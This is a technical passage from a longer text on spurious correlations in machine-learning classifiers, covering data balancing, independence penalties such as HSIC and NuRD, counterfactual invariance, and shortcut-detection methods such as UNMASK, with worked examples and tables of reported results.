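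Reimers and colleagues compared the penalties by training networks to tell cats from dogs. They varied the share of dogs with dark fur and gave the same share of cats light fur, so fur colour was uninformative at 50%. Both penalties used HSIC, with the annotated fur colour in place of a reference model. The table shows accuracy on a balanced test set.

| Dogs with dark fur | Ordinary training | Plain HSIC | HSIC given the label |
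|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80.0% | 75.9% | 80.1% |
| 30% | 85.2% | 83.4% | 86.3% |
| 50% | 85.9% | 86.3% | 86.0% |
| 70% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 85.9% |
| 90% | 77.3% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

The plain penalty did worse than ordinary training in every biased row. The conditional penalty did better than ordinary training, but by less than two points. The penalties differed more on artificial images of green crosses and violet squares, where plain HSIC scored 74.4%, ordinary training 81.9% and conditional HSIC 84.6%. Colour and shape matched in every training image, so the right feature could not be identified from the training data, but it could be from the unbiased validation set that Reimers and colleagues used to choose the settings.

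At 50%, where fur colour and label are independent, the two penalties are nearly tied. Label independence has this effect in general. If f is spurious-free and Y ⟂ S, then

P(f, s) = Σ_y P(y) P(f | y) P(s | y) = P(s) Σ_y P(y) P(f | y) = P(s) P(f)

The first step uses f(X) ⟂ S | Y and the second uses Y ⟂ S. A spurious-free classifier therefore satisfies both kinds of independence once the data are balanced. For the hypothetical f on the 4,000 bird pictures, weighting by P(y) / P(y | s) changes the share of "waterbird" outputs from 79% on water and 11% on land to 30% on both, so a plain penalty no longer penalizes f.

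Weighting the data first would thus remove the flaw in a plain penalty such as ReBias's. Measuring HSIC separately within each class would also remove it, but every batch would need to contain exceptions to the shortcut. When colour matches the digit 99.9% of the time, there is on average only about one exception in every four batches of 256 images.

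## Does label independence suffice when the input mixes label and spurious feature?

Label independence is not enough when the input contains a mixed feature, one that depends on both the label and the spurious feature together. SCILL's theorem excludes this case by assuming that the input consists of C and S, with C ⟂ S | Y. A small example shows what can happen without this assumption.

Let Y and S be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and let the input be their sum, X = Y + S. An ideal reference outputs 50% for every example, so balancing changes nothing. The best target outputs the probability of label 1 given X:

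| Y | S | X | Output of the best f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Among examples with label 1, f outputs 1 if S = 1 and 0.5 if S = 0. Anyone who knows the label can therefore determine S from the output, so f is not spurious-free, even though Y and S are independent.

The reason is that Y ⟂ S does not imply Y ⟂ S | X. The two coins are independent, but if their sum is 1 and S is 1, Y must be 0. Conditioning on a common effect of two independent causes usually makes them dependent, and the input to f, X, is a common effect of Y and S.

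The dependence matters once S and Y are related. If they agree in a share q of examples, f classifies all of those correctly and half of the rest, where it breaks ties at random. Its accuracy is 75% on the balanced data (q = 50%), 95% at q = 90% and 55% at q = 10%.

Using X differently would not fix this, because the only spurious-free classifier gives the same output for every input. Label 1 produces X = 1 or X = 2 depending on S, so a spurious-free f must give the same output for both. Label 0 produces X = 0 or X = 1, so f must give the same output for those two as well.

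### A balanced model that does worse than guessing

In the coin example f never does worse than guessing. Puli and colleagues constructed a family of distributions in which a model trained on perfectly label-independent data can. The label is now a number, and all the noise is normally distributed:

- Y has mean 0 and variance 1
- S = aY + noise (variance 0.5)
- X₁ = Y − S + noise (variance 1.5)
- X₂ = Y + S + noise (variance 0.5)

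Only a changes between training and use. When a = 0, S is independent of Y, and the best prediction is about 0.26X₁ + 0.43X₂, because both measurements rise with Y. Substituting for S gives X₁ = (1 − a)Y + noise and X₂ = (1 + a)Y + noise. X₁ therefore falls as Y rises if a is above 1, and X₂ does if a is below −1, but the model still predicts a higher Y when either measurement is higher.

The sum X₁ + X₂ avoids the problem, because S cancels and leaves 2Y plus noise. The table compares the mean squared errors of the balanced model and a model that uses only the sum. Always predicting 0, the mean of Y, gives an error of 1.

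| a | Balanced model | Sum only |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.21 | 0.33 |
| −2 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 1.39 | 0.33 |

Puli and colleagues measure performance by log-likelihood, which also penalizes unjustified confidence. By this measure, the balanced model is worse than guessing when a is below about −2.1 or above about 5.6. (They give the limits as −1 and 5, but their calculation leaves out the noise that X₁ and X₂ share through S.) These are extreme shifts, since at a = −2.1 the correlation between S and Y is −0.95. A model trained without balancing at a = 1 is already worse than guessing at a = −1, so balancing helps here, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will do at least as well as guessing.

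### A representation to which S adds nothing

The sum is an example of what Puli and colleagues call an uncorrelating representation. This is any Φ(X), computed from the input, that satisfies

Y ⟂ S | Φ(X)

in the balanced data. Once Φ(X) is known, S says nothing more about the label. X itself fails this condition in both examples.

The condition provides a guarantee because it allows S to be added to the prediction without changing it:

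P(y | Φ) = P(y | Φ, s) ∝ P(y) · P(Φ | y, s)

Puli and colleagues assume that only the relation between Y and S changes, while the share of each label and the distribution of inputs given Y and S stay fixed. Both factors on the right are then the same before and after the shift. They prove that a predictor trained on balanced data with such a Φ does at least as well as guessing under every such shift.

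Their Theorem 1 identifies the best uncorrelating representation. Suppose that one of them, Φ*, is maximally blocking, meaning that Y ⟂ Φ(X) | S, Φ*(X) in the balanced data for every other uncorrelating Φ. Then:

1. Φ* predicts Y at least as well as any other uncorrelating representation, whatever the relation between Y and S.
2. No uncorrelating representation carries more information about Y in the balanced data.
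3. Any uncorrelating representation that carries as much information as Φ* also predicts as well under every relation between Y and S.

**Derivation.** Compare Φ* with another uncorrelating Φ.

- S adds nothing to either, so their predictions equal P(y | Φ*, s) and P(y | Φ, s). Since Φ* blocks Φ, the former also equals P(y | Φ*, Φ, s).
- By Bayes' rule, P(y | Φ*, Φ, s) / P(y | Φ, s) = P(Φ* | Φ, y, s) / P(Φ* | Φ, s).
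- Averaged over examples with the same Φ, y and s, the logarithm of this ratio is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative. A change in the relation between Y and S does not alter it.

The first part follows, and the second is the same comparison on the balanced data. If Φ and Φ* carry equal information there, the divergence is zero for every combination of y and s that occurs, so their predictions are equally good after any shift. ∎

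With this theorem, the builder can find the best representation for unseen shifts during training by maximizing information on the balanced data alone. But even the best representation may be useless for predicting the label. For X = Y + S, the only uncorrelating representation is a constant.

### Nuisance-randomized distillation

Puli and colleagues turned the theorem into a method called nuisance-randomized distillation, or NuRD, which has two steps:

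1. **Randomization.** Train a model of P(Y | S), which is a reference model, and use its output to weight the data so that Y ⟂ S. (Another version generates new examples instead.)
2. **Distillation.** Train f on the weighted data to maximize the average log-likelihood of the label minus λ · I((Y, Φ(X)); S).

Here I is mutual information, which is zero only when its two arguments are independent. A separate network, the critic, estimates it by learning to distinguish real combinations of label, representation and S from combinations in which S comes from another example. The penalty is larger when the critic can distinguish them more easily. Only training requires S, so the trained f needs only X as input.

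A penalty on the dependence between Y and S given Φ(X) would match the theorem more closely, but training with it can get stuck. In the Gaussian family, the representation X₂ − X₁ equals 2S plus noise, which is uncorrelating but useless for predicting Y. Any small step from there towards a useful representation can raise the penalty more than it raises the likelihood. The penalty in NuRD's second step rules out such representations because, in data where Y ⟂ S, it is zero exactly when Φ(X) ⟂ S | Y.

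This stronger condition can reduce accuracy, as another construction by Puli and colleagues shows. Suppose a camera identifies the right label 90% of the time by day and is no better than chance at night. Let S be the time of day, which the image also reveals. The best f follows the camera by day and outputs 50% at night. On balanced data, with day and night equally common, it is right 70% of the time. The image is uncorrelating, so a change in the relation between time of day and label can never make f worse than guessing. But f is not spurious-free, because its output depends on S given the label, and every spurious-free classifier in this example can only guess. Robustness therefore doesn't always require a classifier to be spurious-free.

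### Birds and chest X-rays

For Waterbirds, Puli and colleagues built a split with 90% of each kind of bird on its usual background in training and 10% in the test set. S was the border of the picture. For chest X-rays, they combined two collections, MIMIC and CheXpert. In training, 90% of the pneumonia images came from MIMIC and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert, and the test set reversed these proportions. S was the four-pixel border of a 32-by-32-pixel image, and this border contains no lung tissue. Guessing would score 50% on both tasks. They also tested a two-digit version of Colored MNIST, where the best accuracy without colour is 75%.

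| Dataset | ERM, held-out training data | ERM, reversed test | NuRD, held-out training data | NuRD, reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 90% | 10% | 75% | 75% |
| Waterbirds | 91% | 66% | 85% | 83% |
| Chest X-rays | 89% | 37% | 75% | 61% |

On Waterbirds, NuRD came within seven points of the 90% that a network reached after training on pictures with random backgrounds. Cropping out the border did not help. ERM on the cropped images scored 65% on the birds and 39% on the X-rays, because the centre of an image also contains background or traces of the scanner. The border is useful because it correlates with those traces.

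The two NuRD columns also provide a check on f. If a classifier is spurious-free and the share of each label stays fixed, its accuracy must be the same on both sets. The two-point gap on Waterbirds is within the reported uncertainty, but the 14-point gap on X-rays exceeds it. The f for X-rays therefore still depended on something that distinguishes the hospitals, possibly because a thin border reveals only part of what differs between them.

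Because the comparison is with ERM and not with weighting alone, these results don't show how much the penalty contributes. Performance is also sensitive to the penalty's strength, λ. When Puli and colleagues raised λ from 1 to 5, some runs ended near 50%, and the remaining Waterbirds runs averaged 76%. The version of NuRD that generates images scored only 41% on the X-rays.

### When balancing is enough

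Balancing is enough when the data have no mixed feature that the label depends on. As Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) recount in *Beyond Invariance*, Makar and colleagues (2022) proved this for a setting in which Y and S together produce X and only the relation between Y and S changes. They call the correlation purely spurious if some e(X), computed from the input, satisfies two conditions:

- Y ⟂ X | e(X), S: once e(X) and S are known, the rest of the input says nothing about the label.
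- e(X) ⟂ S | Y: S does not affect e(X) except through its correlation with the label.

Here e(X) replaces C in the derivation for SCILL, so the best f on balanced data depends only on e(X). The average loss of this f stays the same when the relation between Y and S changes, and no other classifier with this property does better. Waterbirds fits the assumptions fairly well, with the cut-out bird as e(X). The input X = Y + S does not fit them, because e(X) would have to distinguish X = 1 from X = 2 to satisfy the first condition and treat them alike to satisfy the second.

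Sun and colleagues suspect that purely spurious correlations are common, at least in benchmarks, because simple balancing works well there. But they question whether f should ignore S. Their method uses an unlabelled sample of the new data to estimate how Y and S are related there, then adjusts the classifier's outputs to match. On Colored MNIST and chest X-rays, it outperformed classifiers trained to ignore S when Y and S were strongly correlated in the new data, in either direction. A builder may not have such a sample at training time.

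### Four causal structures

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, extended this analysis to several causal structures. They used annotations of S to give the data the balance that an ideal reference would achieve. In three of their experiments, the classifier had to tell small handwritten digits from large ones, and S was coloured noise at the top of the image. The other experiment used Amazon reviews. The table shows accuracy after training on balanced data.

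| Causal structure | Data like the training data | Test data | Worst group in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y and S affect separate parts of X | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| C causes Y | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| another spurious feature is linked to Y and S | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Y and S affect the same part of X | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

**Separate parts.** This is the purely spurious case, and balancing worked. Without it, test accuracy was 71.7% and worst-group accuracy 38.0%.

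**C causes Y.** In the review task, a review's text influences whether readers find it helpful, so the input causes the label. The spurious feature S was an artificial ending added to common words, such as "thexxxx" or "theyyyy". Balancing removed most of the dependence on S, but Schrouff and colleagues conclude that it reduced accuracy.

The comparison with a model trained on data balanced only by class is weak evidence for that drawback. That model scored 65.8% on data like its training data, where the shortcut helped, but 55.8% on the test data. A better comparison adds a penalty for dependence between f(X) and S. At similar penalty strengths, models trained on the original data did better than models trained on balanced data.

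Balancing can do harm because it can make C and S dependent. Suppose C and S are independent fair coins, and the label Y is 1 with probability 90% when both are 1, 10% when both are 0, and 50% otherwise. After weighting, S no longer predicts Y, but C equals 1 in about 40% of the examples with S = 1 and 60% of those with S = 0. A penalty that makes f(X) independent of S would then limit f's use of C.

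The digits also had another spurious feature, a green cross whose position was correlated with both the label and the noise colour. Balancing on the noise colour left the cross predictive of the label. The same happens to any spurious feature that a reference model fails to capture.

In the mixed-feature experiment, the noise had one colour when Y and S were both 0 and the other colour otherwise. The first colour guaranteed label 0 in the balanced training data, so f learned to rely on it. Worst-group accuracy on the test was 0.0%. If the test images had followed the same colour rule, they would have had the same distribution as the training images and accuracy would not have dropped, so the test must also have changed how the colour depends on Y and S. An accuracy of 0.0% would be expected if the colour followed S alone, because images with label 1 and S = 0 would then have the colour that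 guaranteed label 0 in training. The experiment shows that f relied on the mixed feature, but under a larger shift than a change in the relation between Y and S.

Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing yields the best classifier unaffected by that relation if the original data satisfy

C ⟂ S | Y and R ⟂ (Y, C) | S

where R is the rest of the input. The structure with separate parts satisfies both, and each of the others violates at least one. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so violating them does not prove that balancing will fail.

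Penalizing dependence between f(X) and S given Y markedly raised worst-group accuracy in the case with the mixed feature. In the case with the green cross, the same penalty reduced worst-group accuracy to chance, and Schrouff and colleagues suggest that f came to rely on the cross alone. When balancing fails, a builder therefore needs to know why before adding a penalty.

Schrouff and colleagues tried to diagnose such a failure on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where half of the women but only about 7% of the men have blond hair. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy in detecting blond hair from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below the average of 83.9%. Pretraining the network on other images raised worst-group accuracy only to 72.6%. Training on the original data with the conditional penalty reduced it to 14.6%, which resembled the green-cross case more than the mixed one. They conclude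 that another spurious feature was probably involved, though they could not identify it.

### Spurious features that the label needs

In language, the spurious feature S can be part of what determines the label. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish irrelevant spurious features from insufficient ones. A director's name in a film review is irrelevant, because replacing it does not change the sentiment. The word "not" is insufficient, because it does not determine on its own whether a hypothesis contradicts its premise, but removing it may change the answer.

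They define this distinction with two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that an example's label would change if the feature were replaced.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would produce the label in question.

Both kinds of spurious feature have low sufficiency, but only features like "not" have high necessity. Joshi and colleagues estimated necessity by replacing words in only 20 examples and relabelling them. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap in MNLI and 0 for an artificial "!!" at the end of the hypothesis.

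Word overlap is therefore a poor feature for f to ignore. In the pair about the doctor and the actor, changing one of the shared words usually changes the label. Instead, f needs to learn how overlap combines with grammar, and this combination is a mixed feature.

Joshi and colleagues tested how balancing affects each kind of feature. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, on sentence pairs with either high or low overlap, using equal numbers of each label, and tested it on the other group. Networks trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, especially those labelled "entailment", although overlap had not predicted the label in training. When the pairs were grouped by "!!" instead of overlap, performance was similar across groups. This test is harsher than ordinary balancing because the network never saw the other group, but it shows that the two groups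 can require different skills even when their label counts are equal.

Removing the feature from the network's internal representation was worse. Joshi and colleagues used a method that repeatedly deletes the directions that a linear classifier can use to predict the feature. Word overlap became hard to detect after about 300 rounds, and by then accuracy on high-overlap pairs without entailment had dropped sharply. Removing "!!" had little effect on accuracy.

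They also measured how easily a probe could extract each feature after debiasing, using a compression score that is higher when extraction is easier.

| Training method | Word overlap | "!!" |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| subsampling to balance the data | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| product of experts | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 48.5 |
| Group DRO | 4.7 | 14.7 |

No method made word overlap harder to extract. Joshi and colleagues explain that a network that has learned a combination such as "not good" still encodes that "not" is present. The results for "!!" varied by method, although they conclude that irrelevant features become harder to extract. Subsampling and Group DRO reduced its score greatly, the product of experts reduced it only slightly, and debiased focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the reference classifies well, did not reduce it.

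Necessary features also make results on HANS harder to interpret. RoBERTa-large correctly classified 93.6% of high-overlap pairs without entailment in MNLI, but only 56.2% of those in HANS. HANS includes constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice, so a low score on it can reflect unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on overlap.

Joshi and colleagues isolated the effect with sequences of ten symbols. The label Y was 1 if either the first two symbols matched or the symbol 2 appeared somewhere in the sequence, but not both. S was the presence of a 2. Even when S and Y were independent, a probe could easily extract S from the trained network. This is expected, because a classifier can't determine the label without checking for a 2. A perfect classifier for this task is spurious-free, since its output always equals the label, but adding or removing a 2 without changing the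 first two symbols always flips its output.

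## Does independence of the outputs show that the model ignores the feature?

A trained target model may still respond to S even if f(X) ⟂ S | Y holds exactly. This can happen in the symbol-sequence task, where the model should respond to S, but also when S has no influence on the label.

Counterfactual invariance requires each output to stay the same when S changes, so it rules out such responses. Ordinary data can't confirm that a model meets this requirement, because each photograph shows its bird against only one background. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out which independence conditions an invariant model must satisfy in ordinary data.

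### From invariance to independence

A classifier is counterfactually invariant exactly when its output depends only on the part of the input that S does not affect. The relation between this part and S in the data determines which independence condition the output satisfies. That relation depends on whether the label causes the input or the reverse, and on why S and Y are correlated.

| Causal direction | Source of the correlation between S and Y | Condition that an invariant f satisfies |
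|---|---|---|
| Y causes X | common cause or selection | f(X) ⟂ S given Y |
| X causes Y | common cause | f(X) ⟂ S |
| X causes Y | selection | f(X) ⟂ S given Y |

Film reviews are an example of the first row. The reviewer's star rating (Y) and the film's genre (S) both affect the text. The words that genre does not affect are related to genre only through the rating, so among reviews with the same rating they are independent of genre.

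The second row fits predicting a product review's helpfulness, where the text causes the label. Suppose S is the review's sentiment, and books tend to receive both more positive reviews and more helpful votes. A review's level of detail may be independent of its sentiment overall, but it won't be among helpful reviews, because a helpful review with little detail is more likely to be about a book, and so more likely to be positive. An invariant classifier that relies on detail therefore satisfies f(X) ⟂ S but generally violates f(X) ⟂ S | Y. In data like these, finding that f is spurious-free would usually be evidence against invariance.

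Selection means that S and Y both affect whether an example enters the dataset, as when a dataset includes only films with many reviews. The result in the last row also requires the correlation to be purely spurious.

### Why the converse fails

Veitch and colleagues give two reasons why a model can satisfy the right independence condition without being invariant. One is that independence concerns the distribution of outputs over many examples, while invariance concerns each example. If half the outputs change from 0 to 1 and the other half from 1 to 0, the distribution stays the same.

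Independence of the outputs, f(X) ⟂ S, also does not always mean that S has no effect on f(X). S can still have an effect if the training data lack some values of S, such as a snowy background, or if the analysis leaves out a common cause of S and X. Suppose that older X-ray scanners (S) produce darker images, and that the hospitals with older scanners use longer exposures that brighten the images by the same amount. A classifier that responds to brightness would give outputs independent of the scanner, but the outputs would change if a hospital replaced its scanner and kept its exposure time.

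Independence of the outputs can completely fail to show that the model ignores the feature. For example, suppose the input contains S and a fair coin U that is unrelated to S and Y. The model outputs S xor U, which is 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they match.

| S | U | Output | Output after changing S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

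For either value of S, the output is 1 half the time. Because U is also unrelated to Y, this remains true among examples with the same label. So f(X) ⟂ S and f(X) ⟂ S | Y both hold, yet changing S flips every output.

### How many outputs can change?

The model S xor U only guesses the label, but more useful models can also depend on S while their outputs are independent of it. Fawkes and Evans (2023) analysed the general case in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*. With two classes and two values of S, a model can treat an example in only four ways: output 1 whatever S is, output 0 whatever S is, follow S, or do the opposite of S. Independence requires only that the model follow S as often as it opposes it.

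The table applies this to 100 hypothetical waterbird pictures. "Follows" means that the model outputs "waterbird" on water and "landbird" on land.

| Always "waterbird" | Always "landbird" | Follows background | Opposes background | "Waterbird" outputs on each background | Outputs that change with the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0% |
| 80 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 90% | 20% |
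| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 100% |

The first two rows are indistinguishable in ordinary data, because in both the model outputs "waterbird" for 90% of the pictures on either background. The model in the last row behaves like S xor U. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions implies any bound on how often the output would stay the same if S changed.

Their example yields a bound once the model's accuracy is known. If f classifies 90% of pictures correctly for each combination of label and background, at most 20% of its outputs can change with the background, because each change involves an error on one of the two backgrounds. At 99% accuracy, the limit is 2%. This reasoning assumes that changing S doesn't change the label and that pictures with the same label but different backgrounds don't differ in other ways. Waterbirds roughly fits these assumptions, but the symbol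 sequences do not.

Fawkes and Evans also prove that, among discrete causal models that satisfy the required independence conditions, the invariant ones have measure zero. Someone who picked such a model at random from a continuous distribution would almost never pick an invariant one. But the result concerns exact invariance, so a model that changed its output once in a million examples would not count as invariant. Training also doesn't pick models at random. The theorem is a good reason not to infer invariance from independence, but it doesn't show that trained models are usually far from invariant.

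### A model that needs S and is still robust

A model can also use S heavily without being vulnerable to it. Suppose the input consists of S and a second feature A, which equals Y xor S except that random noise flips it in 10% of examples. A is therefore a mixed feature. The model outputs A xor S.

| Y | S | A without noise | Output | Output after a real change of S | Output after editing S alone |
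|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two uses of S cancel, so the output equals the label except where noise flipped A. The model is therefore 90% accurate whatever the relation between S and Y, and f(X) ⟂ S | Y holds. The model is even counterfactually invariant, because a real change of S also changes A and the output stays the same. But editing S in the input without changing A flips every output.

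A white bird looks darker in shade, so people take the light into account when they judge its colour. A classifier might learn to do the same from the background. If someone then pasted a shaded bird onto a sunny background, the correction would be wrong and the classifier might misjudge the plumage. This would show that the classifier uses the background, but not that it makes mistakes in real photographs, where the same light falls on both the bird and its surroundings.

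Methods based on a reference model can still produce a target model that uses S. If S and Y are independent fair coins, balancing them changes nothing, and the best target is A xor S. Without S, the target could predict the label only at chance, because A alone is uninformative. This model is acceptable if accuracy only has to survive a change in the relation between S and Y, but not if using S is prohibited, perhaps for legal reasons.

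Such exact cancellation is fragile. If A failed to respond to S in 1% of examples, actually changing S would flip the output for that 1%. Fawkes and Evans prove more generally that, for almost all discrete causal models, the only invariant functions are those that use no variable affected by S. If S affects every part of the input, only a constant output is invariant.

### What the independence condition can deliver

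Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that independence does not guarantee invariance, but they regard this as a fundamental limit of observational data. They call the independence condition "in some sense the closest proxy" for invariance that such data allow. The proxy is often enough for accuracy. If only the relation between S and Y changes, a spurious-free f keeps its accuracy, even if changing S would change individual outputs.

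Among invariant models, the one with the lowest loss in training also has the lowest loss after such a shift. This holds under any of the three causal structures, with extra assumptions when the input causes the label. A model that isn't invariant may still do better. Suppose X is 1 only when Y and S are both 1. Then X = 1 guarantees label 1 however Y and S are related, but an invariant model cannot use this information because X also depends on S.

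Veitch and colleagues tested the proxy by fine-tuning BERT with a penalty on differences between its output distributions for different values of S. A marginal penalty compared these distributions over all examples, and a conditional penalty compared them within each label. In the first experiment, BERT predicted the star ratings of Amazon reviews, and S was an artificial ending added to "the" and "and", as in the later experiment by Schrouff and colleagues. Because the ending was artificial, the researchers could swap it to get the exact counterfactual review.

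The ratings cause the text in this dataset, so in theory the conditional penalty is the better choice. With the conditional penalty, swapping the endings changed the predicted label for as few as 1.4% of reviews, compared with 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty. The conditional penalty had little effect on ordinary accuracy, while a marginal penalty strong enough to work well reduced it. These flip rates are far from the worst case that Fawkes and Evans construct, though an artificial word ending is probably easier to ignore than most spurious features.

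In two further experiments, S was the sentiment of the review, and the test swapped positive and negative adjectives. The penalty that matched the causal structure made BERT less sensitive to the swaps. When the label caused the text, the marginal penalty made BERT more sensitive than ordinary training did. The matching penalty also improved accuracy when the relation between sentiment and label changed, but somewhat reduced accuracy on data like the training data.

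On MNLI, with negation words as S, the conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and slightly reduced overall accuracy. The marginal penalty did not help. When the conditional penalty was too strong, BERT gave every pair the same label and worst-group accuracy fell to zero. A constant output satisfies every independence condition and is also invariant, so any test of whether a model uses S needs to be paired with a test of accuracy.

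### Testing with pairs

We can look for responses to S directly by comparing examples that differ only in S. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) uses pairs such as the same digit in two colours or the same bird on two backgrounds. It measures the disagreement rate, the share of pairs for which the model predicts two different classes. For S xor U, this rate would be 100%, although the independence test detects no dependence on S.

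Surner and colleagues also use the pairs in training. Each step first reduces the differences between the model's internal features for the two members of a pair, then trains on the ordinary task. While the disagreement rate is above a threshold, the method limits the size of the ordinary update so that the first update has the larger effect. The pairs often make up less than 3% of the training data. Testing the model fairly afterwards requires new pairs, since it may have learned to give matching outputs only for the pairs it trained on.

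The number of pairs limits what a test can rule out. If 100 randomly chosen pairs show no disagreement, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Comparing only the predicted classes also misses changes in the probabilities. The result also depends on how the pairs were made. If the model computes A xor S, its outputs would always disagree on pairs where only S was edited, but never on pairs where changing S also flipped A.

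Pairs are harder to make when the spurious feature cannot be cut out and replaced. Surner and colleagues tested a hair-colour classifier by using generative image editing to swap the gender of people in portraits. If the editor also changes the hair, the classifier's outputs for the two portraits may differ for reasons unrelated to gender.

Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, let the classifier determine the edit. They encode an image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and shift the code in the direction that lowers the classifier's output. They then feed the new image to a second classifier and calculate

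relative change = change in the second output / change in the first output

A value near 1 suggests that both classifiers use the features that changed, and a value near 0 suggests they do not. On celebrity photographs, the outputs for "male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated, but editing a face to lower one output had little effect on the other. The outputs for "pointy nose" and "smiling" were only weakly correlated, but editing a face changed them together. Correlation between outputs was therefore a poor guide to whether the classifiers shared features.

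On Waterbirds, the relative change between a waterbird classifier and a water classifier was 0.35 after ordinary training and 0.25 after Group DRO. Group DRO seems to have reduced reliance on the background without removing it. But the water classifier was also trained on Waterbirds images, where birds and backgrounds are correlated, so it may have learned to use the bird. If so, even a waterbird classifier that ignored the background would show some relative change. Cohen and colleagues also warn that an autoencoder can reveal only the features it can change, and theirs had difficulty with birds.

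### Finding and editing shortcuts in text

All these tests require someone to suspect a particular feature. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for text classifiers with a method of the same name. It has four stages:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
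2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label, and the method repeats the tests on separate data.
3. A language model rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. The program confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the label. UNMASK then measures how much the classifier's probability for the associated label changes.
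4. The confirmed patterns define groups for debiasing, so nobody has to annotate S.

On MNLI, the first stage produced 625 candidates, and ten of them reached the third. UNMASK counts a pattern as used if removing it lowers the probability by more than three percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01. It confirmed nine of the ten for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of them. The odds ratio compares the odds of the associated label with and without the pattern.

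| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in BERT's probability (points) | Pairs | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| more than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | both |
| hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | both |
| negation in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | both |
| "and", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | 75 | BERT only |
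| "always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | neither |

The pattern in the last row had the strongest association with a label, but UNMASK did not confirm it for either model. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. The principle is right, but this result is weak evidence for it. The estimated effect on BERT was larger than that of a pattern UNMASK did confirm, and with only 27 pairs the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. The difference between the models is better evidence, since three patterns that affected BERT changed RoBERTa's probabilities by less than three points.

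Rewriting errors could also produce an apparent effect. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and judged that 94 preserved the label, including 45 of the 50 from MNLI. If an edit turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, a good classifier should lower its probability of contradiction, possibly by nearly 100 points. If one edit in ten did this, the average could fall by up to 10 points even if the classifier used no shortcut. Four of BERT's nine confirmed effects are smaller than that. But RoBERTa received the same edits, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain the three patterns that only BERT responded to.

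On two sentiment datasets, UNMASK tested 13 patterns, mostly words such as "excellent" and "terrible", and confirmed none. The classifier may still use these words, because an edit that preserves the sentiment has to express it some other way, and the classifier may then use the replacement.

Ravuru and Srivastava point out other limits. A true-or-false program cannot describe a shortcut based on topic or style. An edit that removes a pattern also changes other properties of the text. When several patterns occur in the same example, the method removes them together, so the measured change is an upper bound on the effect of each pattern.

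They also repeated the edits on debiased versions of BERT. The product of experts reduced the average effect of the edits by 52%, with large differences between runs, and raised accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 63.8%. Retraining only the last layer on balanced groups reduced the effect by 62%, but did not improve accuracy on HANS, and worst-group accuracy on MNLI fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. The effect may have shrunk because the retrained layer gave less extreme probabilities in general, so any edit would have changed them less.

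## Why can a trained network still use the feature when the theory says it should not?

The theorems about stratified and weighted data describe the classifier with the lowest expected loss, which assumes unlimited data. A real network trains on a fixed set of examples and often has enough parameters to fit them all. Many classifiers, including some that use S, then have almost zero training loss, and the details of training determine which one the network learns. This may be one reason SCILL reached only 70.9% on Patched-Colored MNIST with the true spurious reference, when 75% was attainable.

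### Weights on a network that fits everything

A weight multiplies a training example's loss. Once that loss is close to zero, it stays close to zero even when multiplied by 8.5, the largest weight in the example with two cues. Weights therefore do little to favour one classifier over another when both fit the training data perfectly.

A more precise result holds for linear classifiers. With labels y coded as +1 and −1, the margin of a classifier f on an example x is y · f(x), which is positive when f is right. If some linear classifier fits all the training examples, gradient descent on the log loss eventually approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients among those that give every example a margin of at least 1. That requirement is the same whether an example has a weight of 8.5 or 0.53. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore point out in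 *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that weighting leads to the same classifier as ordinary training, while discarding majority examples can lead to a different one.

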